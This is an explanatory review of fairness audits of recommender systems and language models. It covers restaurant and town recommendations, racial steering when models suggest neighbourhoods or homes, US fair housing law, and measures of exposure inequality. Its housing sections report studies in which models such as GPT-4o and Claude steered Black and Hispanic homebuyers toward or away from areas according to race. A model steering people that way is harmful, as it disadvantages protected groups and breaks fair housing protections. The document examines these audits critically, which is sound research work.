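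Like Chen and colleagues, Pitenin reports one regression for all his data, so readers can't tell whether the same factors matter in Canggu and in Ubud. The four systems' lists of their 20 most recommended venues also differed, with any two lists sharing between 10 and 14 venues. That is compatible with the overlap in the American audit, since models can differ in which restaurants they recommend most and still leave out the same ones.

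### Which towns models recommend

Language models may influence which town people choose before they choose a restaurant. In *Unequal Opportunities*, Dudy and colleagues (2025) asked models which American cities and towns to visit, move to or start a business in. They found consistent demographic biases in the answers and warned that a "rich-get-richer" effect could widen economic gaps between places.

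*Supplementary material for Unequal Opportunities* (2025) lists six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, and the questions, some of which come from real Reddit posts, such as one asking where in Oregon to open a coffee bookshop. The analysis covers the racial make-up, poverty, income and rents of the recommended places, so it can address race, which the restaurant audit can't. But its units are whole towns, which are even coarser than circles of 5 km, and a city that appears in every answer may still contain neighbourhoods that no model suggests.

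The Theil index, one of the study's measures of inequality, compares only places that a model recommended at least once, as does the Gini index in Bali. If a model named the same five Ohio towns in every answer, the index would be zero, its value for perfect equality, even though the model never recommended any other town in the state. The researchers also calculate the share of recommendations that go to the top five places, which would be 100% in this case and would reveal the concentration.

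The kind of text a model draws on can also change which places are at a disadvantage. In *Is Your Chatbot a Tourist or a Townie?*, Gao and Thebault-Spieker (2026) tested models on over 12,000 questions about local life. The models did better on cities than on rural areas when the questions were based on local news. But when the questions were based on social media, they struggled more with densely populated places, where conversations were more complex and full of slang.

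## Neighbourhoods and homes recommended by language models

People also ask language models where to live, and the main question is which areas a model shows to whom. As in the job website example, every district's total exposure can look fair even if Black and white users see different districts. In the United States, the Fair Housing Act of 1968 prohibits steering, which means directing people towards or away from areas according to their race or another protected characteristic.

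Fair housing groups detect steering by paired testing. Two testers with similar incomes and needs but of different races visit the same estate agent and ask for the same kind of home. If the agent repeatedly sends them to different areas, race is the likely reason. Neither tester can notice this alone, because each sees only one plausible list. An auditor can run the same test on a language model by changing one word in a prompt, but has to repeat it many times because the answers vary.

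The Pennsylvania Gazette describes an informal paired test. Elizabeth Delmelle, an urban researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, asked ChatGPT about living in West Philadelphia. It advised her to avoid anything beyond 51st Street and not to go south of 65th Street in Kingsessing. When she added that she was helping a Black family, it replied that Kingsessing, with its long history as a majority-Black neighbourhood, might be a wonderful place for them. But she had also asked whether this information changed the advice, which may have prompted a different answer. A proper paired test would use a new conversation for each version of the question.

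### GPT-4 in ten cities

Liu, So and colleagues (2024) ran the first large audit, *Racial Steering by Large Language Models*. They asked GPT-4 about renting and buying homes in the ten largest American cities where minorities are the majority, using 168,000 prompts that varied the person's race, gender, sexuality, family status and source of income.

They found racial steering, and that GPT-4 recommended neighbourhoods with lower scores on an opportunity index to minority homeseekers. The index adds up seven standardised census measures, such as income, rent, poverty and unemployment, with signs set so that a higher total is better. They also found "default whiteness": when the prompt did not mention race, the recommendations were closest to those for white people.

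### Seven models in four cities

Samad, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment*, extended this design to seven models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1, DeepSeek V3, Mistral Large and Grok 2. All four researchers work for the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), which campaigns against housing discrimination. They told each model to act as an estate agent in Chicago, Houston, Los Angeles or New York and to suggest five zip codes to a homebuyer from another state. The buyer was Black, Hispanic, white or of unstated race. There were three types of prompt:

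- The baseline prompt gave only the city and the buyer's race.
- The preference prompt added one of four descriptions, such as a family wanting good schools and a safe, quiet area, or a buyer wanting nightlife and public transport.
- The inference prompt also told the model to infer the buyer's priorities and base its recommendations on them.

The study covered four cities, four kinds of buyer and nine versions of the prompt (one baseline, four with preferences and four with inference). Running each combination 20 times produced 2,880 answers per model and 20,160 in total.

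The researchers then calculated how often each zip code appeared in the recommendations to each kind of buyer, and correlated that frequency with its racial make-up. They used Spearman's correlation, which compares how the zip codes rank on the two measures and ranges from −1 to +1. A positive value for Black buyers means that the model tended to recommend zip codes with larger shares of Black residents to them more often.

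The table below counts the correlations that the paper's appendix lists as significant at the 5% level. Each cell covers 21 tests, one for each combination of model and prompt type. "Towards" means towards areas with more residents of the buyer's own group.

| City | Black buyers | Hispanic buyers | White buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 4 towards | 2 towards, 3 away | 6 towards |
| Chicago | 5 towards | 2 towards | 5 towards, 1 away |
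| Los Angeles | 7 towards | 3 towards | 7 towards |
| Houston | 1 towards, 2 away | 7 away | 8 towards |

The models' recommendations clearly vary with the buyer's race in some places. Of 252 tests, 63 were significant, whereas chance alone would produce about 13. Samad and colleagues do not mention a correction for multiple testing, but about 23 results would remain significant under the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, including seven for Black buyers and 11 for white buyers.

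Averaging over cities would hide differences in the results for Hispanic buyers. In Houston, all seven correlations point away from Hispanic areas, while in Los Angeles all three point towards them. Across all four cities, seven point towards Hispanic areas and ten point away, so a pooled figure could easily be near zero.

### How different are the cities?

Samad and colleagues conclude that "the city is not a neutral testing unit", meaning an auditor cannot assume that a result from one housing market holds in another. They argue that the place is part of what the auditor is measuring, so testing several cities is more than a routine robustness check.

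Their evidence for this varies in strength. They report that steering of Black buyers was strongest in Los Angeles, where three models steered at baseline, compared with one in each of the other cities. Mistral Large's correlation there was 0.90. That number looks less impressive once one works out how many zip codes it covers. For a correlation over n zip codes, the test statistic is

$$t = \rho\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-\rho^2}}$$

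and a correlation of 0.90 with the reported p-value of 0.002 implies that n is 8. Los Angeles has around a hundred zip codes. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 0.98, and the difference from Chicago's baseline result of 0.52 (for Grok 2) is only about 1.7 standard errors. With the preference and inference prompts, Los Angeles and Chicago each had two models that steered Black buyers towards Black areas.

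Houston was the one city where steering of Black buyers disappeared or reversed. At baseline, Claude's recommendations leaned towards Black areas, with a correlation of 0.55. With preferences added, Llama's and Grok's leaned away from them, and with the inference prompt no model showed a significant correlation. The evidence for a reversal depends on two p-values of 0.04, and neither is significant after correction, so it is safer to say that Houston showed no clear steering than that steering reversed there.

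The evidence that models steered Hispanic buyers away from Hispanic areas in Houston is stronger. Llama did this with all three types of prompt, and all three results remain significant after correction. With the inference prompt, GPT-4o's correlation for Hispanic buyers was +0.28 in Los Angeles and −0.31 in Houston. The p-values imply about 71 and 44 zip codes, so the difference is about three standard errors. This comparison was picked afterwards from many possible ones, but the researchers' conclusion needs this kind of test, and they do not report one.

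The reason Houston differs is unknown. Samad and colleagues suggest that rapid gentrification may have weakened the link between race and place there, but they do not test this. They also say that Liu and colleagues found more steering in more segregated cities. The baseline results do not fit that pattern well, because they are stronger in Los Angeles than in Chicago, where Samad and colleagues say segregation is more entrenched. Four cities are too few to establish why the results vary.

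The clearest example of steering comes from Chicago. When families with two small children wanted good schools, parks, safety and a sense of community, GPT-4o and Claude recommended majority-Black zip codes on the South Side to Black families, many with low opportunity scores. For the same request, white and Hispanic families and those whose race was not stated mostly got zip codes on the North Side, where scores were generally positive. This comparison is very close to a paired test. Outside Houston, there was little steering when buyers gave only a budget, a commute and a type of house. Averaging over the four sets of preferences would have blurred the difference between groups in Chicago.

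### What a same-race correlation can miss

A correlation for one group of buyers does not compare that group with any other. If Black, white and Hispanic buyers all get mostly white areas, the correlation for white buyers will be positive even though the model has treated all three groups alike. Something similar happened with the inference prompt in Houston, where Black and Hispanic buyers also got significantly whiter zip codes. Samad and colleagues plot the results for buyers of unstated race, but their tables include no test of whether naming a race changed the correlation.

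Complete steering can also leave no correlation at all. Suppose a model always recommends the same five zip codes to Black buyers, each about 90% Black, and always the same five to white buyers, each about 3% Black. If every zip code within a list appears equally often, no correlation can be calculated, because the calculation evidently covers only zip codes that the model recommended at least once. Gemini's answers to some of the white buyers varied too little for the researchers to calculate a correlation. Comparing the average share of Black residents in the two lists would show a gap of about 87 percentage points in this example, and the same comparison would work for Gemini.

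The researchers also conclude that adding preferences generally increased the number of models that steered. Significant correlations rose from 18 at baseline to 25 with preferences and 20 with inference. But the number pointing towards the buyer's own group was 17, 17 and 16 respectively, so the whole increase came from correlations pointing away from it. The prompts with preferences also had 80 answers for each model, city and group, compared with 20 at baseline, which makes significant results easier to get.

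Samad and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The models were already old when the paper appeared, and zip codes are coarse units, as in the Yelp audit. Real users rarely tell a chatbot their race, though the chatbot may infer it from a name or earlier conversations.

### Real listings in New York

*Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (Lo, 2026) tested which homes language models recommend to 150 invented renters in New York, each with a budget, a minimum number of bedrooms and a maximum commute. For each renter, Lo assembled 120 real listings, of which 40 met all the requirements and 80 failed exactly one. GPT-5.6 Luna picked five listings for every renter, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 did so for only 60 of them.

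Every request came in four versions: with no name, with a white-sounding name, with a Black-sounding name, and with a sentence saying the renter had a housing voucher. The listings and their order stayed the same across the four versions, so list position could not explain a difference between them.

The models usually met the explicit requirements. With direct prompting, about 2% of Luna's recommendations broke a requirement, compared with 67% of random picks. The models were much worse at finding cheap homes. Even when renters said that rent mattered most, Luna's recommendations cost $606 a month more than the five cheapest suitable listings. In a separate test with only suitable listings, its five picks included the cheapest listing 94% of the time when there were ten candidates and 54% when there were 80. As with restaurants, giving the models a candidate set stopped them from inventing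 places, but they still overlooked some of the candidates.

In the main test, Luna chose homes with shorter commutes and higher rents than Lo's benchmark, so cheap homes further out probably lost exposure regardless of who was asking. This could harm outlying neighbourhoods even though it isn't steering. Lo does not report which boroughs the overlooked homes were in.

Lo looked for steering by matching each recommended home to its census tract, a much smaller area than most New York zip codes, and comparing seven tract characteristics: income, rent, rent burden, the share of renters, and the shares of non-white, Black and Hispanic residents. Testing these across three identity cues and five combinations of model and method gave 105 tests, none of which was significant after correction. For Luna with direct prompting, the typical recommended tract was 4.2% Black when the renter gave no name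 and 4.7% Black with either kind of name.

### Why both audits can be right

In the audit by Samad and colleagues, the model chooses which areas to recommend, while in Lo's it only re-ranks the homes it is given. Lo suggests that steering may occur when a model chooses areas but not when it ranks known homes. Lo stresses that the audit cannot prove this because it had no open-ended arm. The proposed follow-up would test the same renters with a fixed list, a list the model retrieves itself, and no list.

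There is already evidence that a fixed list is not enough. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) found that questionnaires about racism do not predict what models do. To measure behaviour, they reran the task from Liu and colleagues in the same ten cities, but made each model choose five neighbourhoods from a list of 20. The prompts were identical except for whether the user was white or Black.

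Nearly all of the 16 models recommended neighbourhoods with higher opportunity scores to White users. The smallest model's gap was 0.01, no more than noise. The other gaps ranged from 0.86 to 3.21, and the median for all 16 was about 2.4. Since the index adds up seven standardised measures, a gap of 2.4 averages roughly a third of a standard deviation per measure. The paper combines all ten cities into one score per model, so readers can't tell whether the gap exists in each city.

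The information available to the model about the options may therefore matter as much as whether there is a list. Jung and colleagues gave the model only neighbourhood names and the user's race, so it had almost nothing except race with which to tailor an answer. Lo's renters stated a budget, a size and a commute, and every listing included corresponding figures.

The audits also use different identity cues, and a stated race is harder to ignore than a name at the end of a message. Lo's names signal class as well as race, since the white-sounding ones tend to belong to people with better-educated mothers. Lo argues that this should have made a difference easier to find, which is true if models respond to names at all. The models in Lo's audit are also newer and may steer less. New York was not an extreme case even in the open-ended audit, where only 4 of the 21 tests for Black buyers were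 significant.

### A non-significant result and a demonstrated equivalence

A non-significant result means that the data are compatible with no effect, but they may be equally compatible with a large one. To show that an effect is practically absent, an auditor has to choose in advance the smallest effect that would matter in each direction, then show that the true effect very probably lies between these two limits. The usual method is a pair of one-sided tests, one to rule out effects above the upper limit and the other to rule out effects below the lower limit. Both tests pass at the 5% level when the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the limits.

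Lo ran such a test, with a limit of $50 a month, to see whether a precise instruction to minimise rent brings recommendations closer to the cheapest listings than saying only that rent matters most. This question is unrelated to identity. The last row of this table adds the effect of mentioning a voucher to Claude, with an interval estimated from its p-value.

| Comparison | Change in monthly rent gap | 90% interval | Significant? | Within $50? |
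|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise instruction, Luna, 150 renters | +$3 | −$11 to +$18 | No | Yes |
| Precise instruction, Luna, 55 renters | +$24 | −$6 to +$54 | No | No |
| Voucher, Claude, 60 renters | −$28 | −$41 to −$14 | Yes | Yes |

Neither of the first two results is statistically significant, but only the larger sample shows that the instruction makes no material difference. The voucher result is statistically significant but too small to matter by the $50 standard.

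Lo did not run equivalence tests on the identity cues, and warns that their effects on rent could be as large as $350 a month without being detected. This seems too pessimistic. The Black-sounding names changed Luna's rent gap by $7.82 (p = 0.53), which implies a standard error of about $12.50. The $350 probably describes how much the difference varied between renters. Dividing that spread by the square root of 150 gives a standard error of about $15 for the average, close to what the p-values imply. If so, the average effects of both kinds of name and of the voucher on Luna's rents were within $50.

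The paper does not rule out a meaningful effect on neighbourhoods, because it sets no limit for a meaningful change in a tract's racial make-up and gives no intervals for the 105 tests. The smallest p-value, 0.0015, was for the voucher's effect on Claude, which recommended tracts where the non-white share of residents was 2.15 percentage points higher. After correction for the 105 tests, the p-value rises to 0.158. But the uncorrected 90% interval is about 1 to 3.3 points, so the result would fail an equivalence test with a limit of two points. Lo rightly recommends testing this effect again as a single hypothesis.

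Lo also applied a rule against reporting any effect smaller than the variation between repeated answers to the same prompt. This helps avoid mistaking randomness for bias, but it is too strict for small, steady effects. A real two-point shift would still show up after the question was repeated enough times to average out the randomness.

### Where a local effect could hide

The range of neighbourhoods in Lo's data is narrow. The median listing costs 1.76 times what recent unsubsidised movers typically pay in New York. Manhattan is over-represented, while the Bronx has 19% of the city's rented homes but 12% of the listings. The recommended tracts have a median household income of around $158,000, compared with about $82,000 for the typical tract in the city, and are about 38% non-white, compared with about 76%. If nearly all the suitable homes for a renter are in wealthy, mostly white areas,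 even a model that strongly steered renters could not change the figures much. Lo makes the same point and therefore treats the result as weaker evidence.

A less obvious problem is that Lo describes each set of five homes by its median tract. Suppose the five tracts are 2%, 3%, 4%, 5% and 6% Black. If the model replaced the last two homes with homes in tracts that are 60% and 70% Black whenever the renter had a Black-sounding name, the median would still be 4%, so the test would show no change. The mean would rise from 4% to about 28%.

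Opposite effects can also cancel out between renters, as they can between cities. The 150 renters work in Midtown, Downtown Manhattan or Downtown Brooklyn, and a name could shift the recommendations one way for those working in Brooklyn and the other way for those working in Manhattan. The paper doesn't break down its results by workplace or borough.

Lo's results hint that identity cues may have raised the Hispanic share of recommended tracts for some renters and lowered it for others. Lo reports how much tract characteristics varied between the four versions of a request, divided by how much they varied between repeats of the same version. With three repeats per version, noise alone should give a ratio of about a third, if the calculation compares averages for each renter. Six of the seven ratios are between 0.30 and 0.43, but the ratio for the Hispanic share is 0.65, even though the average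 Hispanic share was the same in all four versions. The way the ratio was computed could also explain the higher ratio, and rerunning the analysis by workplace would be an easy check.

### What fair housing law asks of a disparity

The Fair Housing Act protects people from discrimination by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, disability and family status. New York City's law adds source of income, which covers vouchers. Courts recognise two kinds of claim. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact means applying a neutral policy that harms one group more than others without sufficient justification. (These are the legal meanings, which differ from the ranking constraints of the same names.)

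A statistical disparity does not prove either claim. The Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Act in 2015, in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project*, but required plaintiffs to identify a policy that causes the disparity. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) had set out a test in 2013 that shifts the burden of proof between the parties, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations* (2026). The plaintiff must show that a practice has a discriminatory effect. The defendant can answer that the practice serves a legitimate and substantial interest, but the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory practice would serve the same interest.

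Steering by stated race fits disparate treatment better. If GPT-4o recommends the South Side to a Black family and the North Side to an otherwise identical white family, the difference between the two answers is the evidence, as it would be with a human agent. A null average over many cities would be a poor defence, because a family steered in Chicago is no better off if the model steers nobody in Houston. It is less clear who would be liable. Samad and colleagues point out that human agents have legal duties and licences, and that nothing similar yet exists for language models.

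Anyone challenging a model's tendency to recommend white or expensive areas to everyone would have to bring a disparate-impact claim. On 14 January 2026, HUD (2026) proposed to remove its discriminatory-effects regulations, the federal rules for such claims, and leave the interpretation of disparate impact to the courts. In its summary, reproduced in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Rule* (2026), HUD objects that the regulations presume unlawful discrimination whenever outcomes vary between protected groups. This objection overstates the 2013 test, which also required a plaintiff to link the disparity to a specific practice.

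The change was not yet final in the latest official document, a supplemental proposal in which HUD says the January rule "would remove" the regulations. In September 2026, NFHA (2026) likewise described the administration as moving to eliminate the standard. It also welcomed guidance from fourteen state attorneys general that federal and state civil rights protections remain enforceable.

Even a final rule would leave the Act and the 2015 decision in place. Georgetown Law's *What HUD’s Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* predicts that the protections would survive but become harder to enforce. The rule would not affect state fair housing laws, including those that expressly allow disparate-impact claims (Financial Services Perspectives, 2026). The legal consequences of the same recommendations could therefore depend on the state as well as the city.

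## Single businesses and single review lists

An average over a neighbourhood can mislead in the same way as an average over cities, because businesses in the same neighbourhood may get very different amounts of exposure. Suppose a map app shows one restaurant per search, so a restaurant's exposure is the share of searches in which it appears. Two neighbourhoods each have ten restaurants and 100 people searching.

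| Neighbourhood | Searches showing the top restaurant | Searches showing each of the other nine | Mean exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | 10 | 10 | 0.10 |
| West | 91 | 1 | 0.10 |

A regression of exposure on neighbourhood gives a coefficient of exactly zero, even though nine of the ten owners in the west each get a tenth of the exposure that each owner in the east gets. A per-city analysis doesn't reveal this gap if both neighbourhoods are in the same city.

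### Searches "near me"

*Analyzing 'Near Me' Services* (2020) measured the exposure of individual hotels and restaurants on Google, Yelp and Booking.com in New York and San Francisco. Results for nearby places depend on the searcher's location, and only the platforms know where people really search, so the researchers used check-ins, which people post on the Foursquare app to share where they are. They grouped the check-ins into clusters and added landmarks, which gave them 1,560 search points in New York and 899 in San Francisco.

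A business's exposure is then a weighted sum over the search points q:

$$E(i) = \sum_q w_q\, v(\text{rank}_q(i)), \qquad v(r) = 0.144 \times 0.856^{\,r-1}$$

Here w is the share of searches that start at a point, and v is a position discount that falls by 14.4% with each rank. The first ten places get 79% of all attention, and 20th place gets 5% as much as first place, compared with 23% under the standard log discount.

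The researchers then compared exposure with star ratings, which they used as a measure of merit. In New York, 51.7% of highly rated places on Google had low exposure, as did 16% of those on Booking.com. In San Francisco, the figures were 11.8% on Yelp and 25% on Booking.com. Highly rated places were still more likely to get high exposure than poorly rated ones.

These percentages depend on the cutoff for "low" exposure. If half of all places fall below it, a ranking that ignores ratings will put about half of the highly rated places there too. The Google figure is therefore alarming only if the low-exposure class is well under half of all places.

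Some places may also owe their high ratings to luck. If individual reviews have a standard deviation of 1.2 stars, an average over eight reviews has a standard error of 0.42 stars, compared with 0.04 for 800 reviews. A platform therefore has good reason not to put a restaurant with eight enthusiastic reviews at the top. But an auditor who excludes restaurants with few reviews may also exclude some that have few because the platform never shows them.

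### Where the searches start

The researchers distinguish two causes of unequal exposure. Position bias comes from the order of each list, because one of two equally good hotels near the same landmark has to rank above the other. Popularity bias arises because more people search from some places than from others, so a hotel in a district where few people search gets less exposure even if it comes first in every search made nearby.

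To separate position bias from the effect of popularity, the researchers calculated exposure once with equal weights for all search points and once with weights proportional to check-ins. The percentages above use equal weights, so they measure position bias. The effect of popularity appears only in the paper's charts.

The choice of weights can determine the result. Suppose a city has two equally good cafés, one downtown and one in a suburb. Each ranks first in searches from its own area and never appears in searches from the other. The auditor has ten search points, eight of them downtown.

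| Weights | Downtown café's share of exposure | Suburban café's share |
|---|---|---|
| Every search point equally | 80% | 20% |
| Check-ins, 95% of them downtown | 95% | 5% |
| Residents, half of them downtown | 50% | 50% |

The platform's lists are the same in all three rows, but the downtown café gets four times as much exposure as the suburban one, 19 times as much or the same amount, depending on the row. Even when every search point has equal weight, a district with more points counts for more. Since the points in the study came from check-ins and landmarks, the equal-weight results probably include some popularity bias too. Check-ins also miss many ordinary searches. For example, someone at home in Queens looking for a takeaway has no reason to check in on Foursquare.

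The nine-city Yelp audit avoided this problem by searching each city as a whole, but this left out all searches near home. Platforms could settle the matter by publishing how many searches start in each district.

Google tells business owners that its local results depend mainly on relevance, distance from the customer and popularity. A platform that ranks this way could reduce position bias by rotating the order of similar places nearby. It could do much less about popularity bias without sending people further than they want to go. It is therefore fairer to criticise a platform for position bias, although popularity bias may do more damage to a business on a quiet street.

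### Inequality inside a neighbourhood

The Gini index condenses the difference between the eastern and western neighbourhoods into one number. Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation Measures of Individual Item Fairness for Recommender Systems*, give the formula for exposure, with the n items sorted from least to most exposed:

$$G = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{n} (2j-n-1)\,E_j}{n\sum_{j=1}^{n} E_j}$$

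The Gini coefficient is the average absolute difference in exposure between two randomly drawn items, divided by twice the mean exposure. It is 0 for the east and 0.81 for the west.

In theory the index runs from 0 to 1, but often it can't reach either end. With ten restaurants the maximum is 0.9, even if one gets all the exposure. Longer lists lower the maximum because a restaurant can't fill two places in the same list. Suppose a neighbourhood has 12 restaurants and every search lists the same ten. If every place in the list counts equally, the index is only 0.17, although two restaurants never appear. The minimum can also be well above 0. Three lists of ten can show at most 30 of 100 restaurants, so the index can't fall below 0.70. Rampisela and colleagues correct the measure so that the most equal possible outcome scores 0 and the least equal scores 1. Without this correction, comparing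 a small neighbourhood with a large one can be very misleading.

The Gini index also doesn't split neatly into inequality between groups and inequality within them. Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, recommend generalised entropy, a family of measures that does. One version is half the squared ratio of the standard deviation to the mean:

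$$I = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_i\left[\left(\frac{E_i}{\mu}\right)^2-1\right] = \underbrace{\sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\left(\frac{\mu_g}{\mu}\right)^2 I_g}_{\text{within groups}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{2}\sum_g\frac{n_g}{n}\left[\left(\frac{\mu_g}{\mu}\right)^2-1\right]}_{\text{between groups}}$$

For the 20 restaurants, the part of the inequality between neighbourhoods is zero and the part within them is 1.82. An auditor who compares neighbourhood means would therefore miss all of it.

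Real data can be almost as lopsided. Speicher and colleagues applied the measure to software that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend, scoring each defendant by how favourably the software treated them. Total inequality reached about 0.6, but the part between groups defined by race and gender never exceeded 0.01. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because yes-or-no predictions treat individuals very unequally even when group averages are close. Speicher and colleagues also prove that dividing groups further can never reduce the part between groups, as with the gaps between continents.

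Rampisela and colleagues found a large difference between group and individual inequality in recommendations for music as well as films. For music, the Gini index was 0.16 between groups of listeners and 0.46 between individual listeners. Inequality was greater within groups than between them in every grouping of users the researchers tried. They expect similar results for the items being recommended, but didn't test this.

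### Closing one gap and opening another

A correction that targets group averages can make exposure less equal within the groups. For example, the easiest way to raise the west's mean exposure would be to promote its one famous restaurant.

Pellegrini, Faraco and Deldjoo (2023), in *Fairness for All*, found something similar in recommendations of luxury beauty products. They divided the products into a popular and a less popular group, then reordered the lists to bring the two groups' exposure closer together. The gap fell from 46.18 to 22.56 on their scale. But their score for how many little-known products appeared within each group also fell, from 0.74 to 0.29, because the lists now favoured the best-known products in both groups. The researchers suspect that the fixed threshold between the two groups caused this.

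Adding a bonus for obscure products reduced the gap further, to 6.42, and brought the score for little-known products back up to 0.42, with almost no loss of accuracy compared with the original lists. A much larger bonus raised the score to 0.88 but cut accuracy by 42%. However, the score doesn't measure how many different products are recommended, so a system could score well by recommending the same little-known face cream to everyone.

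Speicher and colleagues saw the same trade-off in the reoffending data. As they tightened a constraint on the difference in error rates between white and non-white defendants, inequality among white defendants rose, and at some settings total inequality rose too.

### Who gets read in a list of reviews

The reviews on a restaurant's page are also ranked. In *R-Fairness*, Balzotti, Firmani and colleagues (2025) studied which reviewers get the most exposure in such lists. They grouped reviewers rather than businesses. On Yelp, the groups were based on number of reviews, number of fans, years since joining and attitude. "Haters" give fewer than two stars on average, "supporters" give more than four, and everyone else is "normal". On Amazon, they guessed gender from usernames and used a language model to classify each review as positive, negative or neutral.

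The data cover about 7 million Yelp reviews of 150,000 businesses in 11 metropolitan areas, and about 800,000 Amazon reviews of 213 products. The researchers first measured each business or product separately. They found that mean exposure hardly varied between groups, because most ranks on a long list have similar exposure. They therefore divided each group's total exposure by the most it could have had, which is its total if its reviews filled the top places:

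$$\text{ratio exposure}(g) = \frac{\sum_{e \in g} 1/\log_2(1+\text{rank}_e)}{\sum_{i=1}^{|g|} 1/\log_2(1+i)}$$

This measure separates the groups better, but partly because it depends on their size. If 100 reviews are in random order, a group with one review has an expected score of 0.21, a group with ten has 0.46 and a group with 50 has 0.81. With 54 "normal" reviewers and six haters, the expected scores are 0.83 and 0.38, a ratio of 2.2. A random order would therefore produce almost exactly the result that Balzotti and colleagues describe as a notable exception. They note that larger groups tend to score higher, but find that normal reviewers score only about twice as high as haters, although there are about ten times as many of them.

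Another measure is based on whether less useful reviews rank above more useful ones from a different group, with usefulness judged by readers' votes. It runs from −1 to 1, and a positive value means a group gets more exposure than its votes justify. On Amazon it was close to zero for every group, because the reviews were nearly in order of votes. On Yelp it ranged from −1 to 1 for every group, so each group was over-exposed at some businesses and under-exposed at others, and an average over businesses could easily be near zero.

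Both results warrant caution. Reviews at the top collect more votes because more people see them, so Amazon's near-zero values may partly reflect the feedback loop. For Yelp, the researchers used a dataset that the company offers for download, and the fields they list for each review do not include its position on the website. If they used the order in the dataset, the wide range may have little to do with what Yelp's users see.

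### From one restaurant to a whole search

People usually read the top few reviews of one restaurant and then move on to the next, so Balzotti and colleagues weight each restaurant's result by that restaurant's exposure in the search, then average over the restaurants where the group appears. Their worked example has two restaurants with four reviews each, from reviewers in groups X and Y. They calculate the mean exposure of Y, and the same formula gives the figures for X.

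| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| First restaurant (reviews in the order X, Y, X, Y) | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Second restaurant (Y, Y, X, X) | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| Whole search | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Whole search with the restaurants swapped | 0.47 | 0.58 |

The groups tie overall, although one group is well ahead at each restaurant. Swapping the restaurants puts Y in the lead without moving any reviews.

The researchers tested this on 71 Italian restaurants in Santa Barbara, using the first 15 reviews of each. They sorted the restaurants by distance from the centre, stars, number of reviews, and price (ascending and descending). The groups' scores changed with the sort order, and some pairs of groups changed places. The overall pattern also differed from the results for single businesses, where groups that wrote more reviews almost always got more exposure. In the Santa Barbara searches, with exposure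 adjusted for votes, reviewers with 21 to 50 reviews and those with 51 to 100 did about as well as those with one to five, or better, although each of these two groups wrote a smaller share of all reviews.

The averaging rule may contribute to such differences because it skips restaurants where a group is absent. A group that appears only at the top restaurant would score more than four times as high as a group that does equally well at all 71 restaurants. The paper suggests that the treatment of groups may differ between business districts and residential neighbourhoods, but it does not compare areas within a city.

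### Noise and quality

One objection to studying single businesses is that their figures are noisy, so an audit with few searches would find inequality that is due to chance. Even if ten restaurants in a neighbourhood were all equally likely to appear, the Gini index of their appearances would average about 0.48 after ten searches, 0.16 after 100 and 0.02 after 10,000.

The remedy is to run more searches and compare the result with what equal chances would produce, instead of with zero. After 100 searches, the west's 0.81 is far above the 0.16 expected from equal chances, so luck can't explain it. Noise is a reason to avoid naming a particular restaurant as a victim on thin evidence, but it doesn't justify reporting only the mean.

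The other objection is that some restaurants deserve more exposure. Ranking at random can easily bring the Gini index to zero, but few diners would want that. The usual reply is to compare exposure with merit, as in the "near me" study. If the west's top restaurant has 4.6 stars and the others have 4.5, quality hardly justifies 91 times as much exposure. But ratings are part of the same feedback loop as clicks, since Google says that more reviews and positive ratings can improve a business's ranking.

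Leek, in *How Google Maps quietly allocates survival across London’s restaurants*, tried to avoid this problem by analysing more than 13,000 restaurants. Leek predicted each one's Google rating from its number of reviews, cuisine, price, location and similar features, and treated restaurants rated higher than predicted as underrated. This is a sensible way to choose a restaurant, but without data on rank or exposure, it can't show that Google under-exposes the underrated ones.

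A better reply is to ask how much of the inequality benefits users. In *Robustness Analysis of Pareto-based Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance*, Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2026) calculate a frontier of the best available compromises, where exposure can't be made more equal without making the recommendations less relevant. They then measure how far a system is from a chosen point on that frontier. Choosing a system by averaging its fairness and relevance scores can lead to the wrong choice. In their example, the system with the highest average (0.55) is 0.58 away from the balanced point, while one with an average of 0.50 is 0.38 away.

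A system below the frontier can reduce some inequality without losing relevance, while a system on it can't. If the west's ten restaurants are equally good, showing them in turn would serve diners just as well, so the whole 0.81 is avoidable. If the top one is much better, part of the 0.81 is justified. Either way, the calculation requires an estimate of relevance, which the feedback loop can distort.
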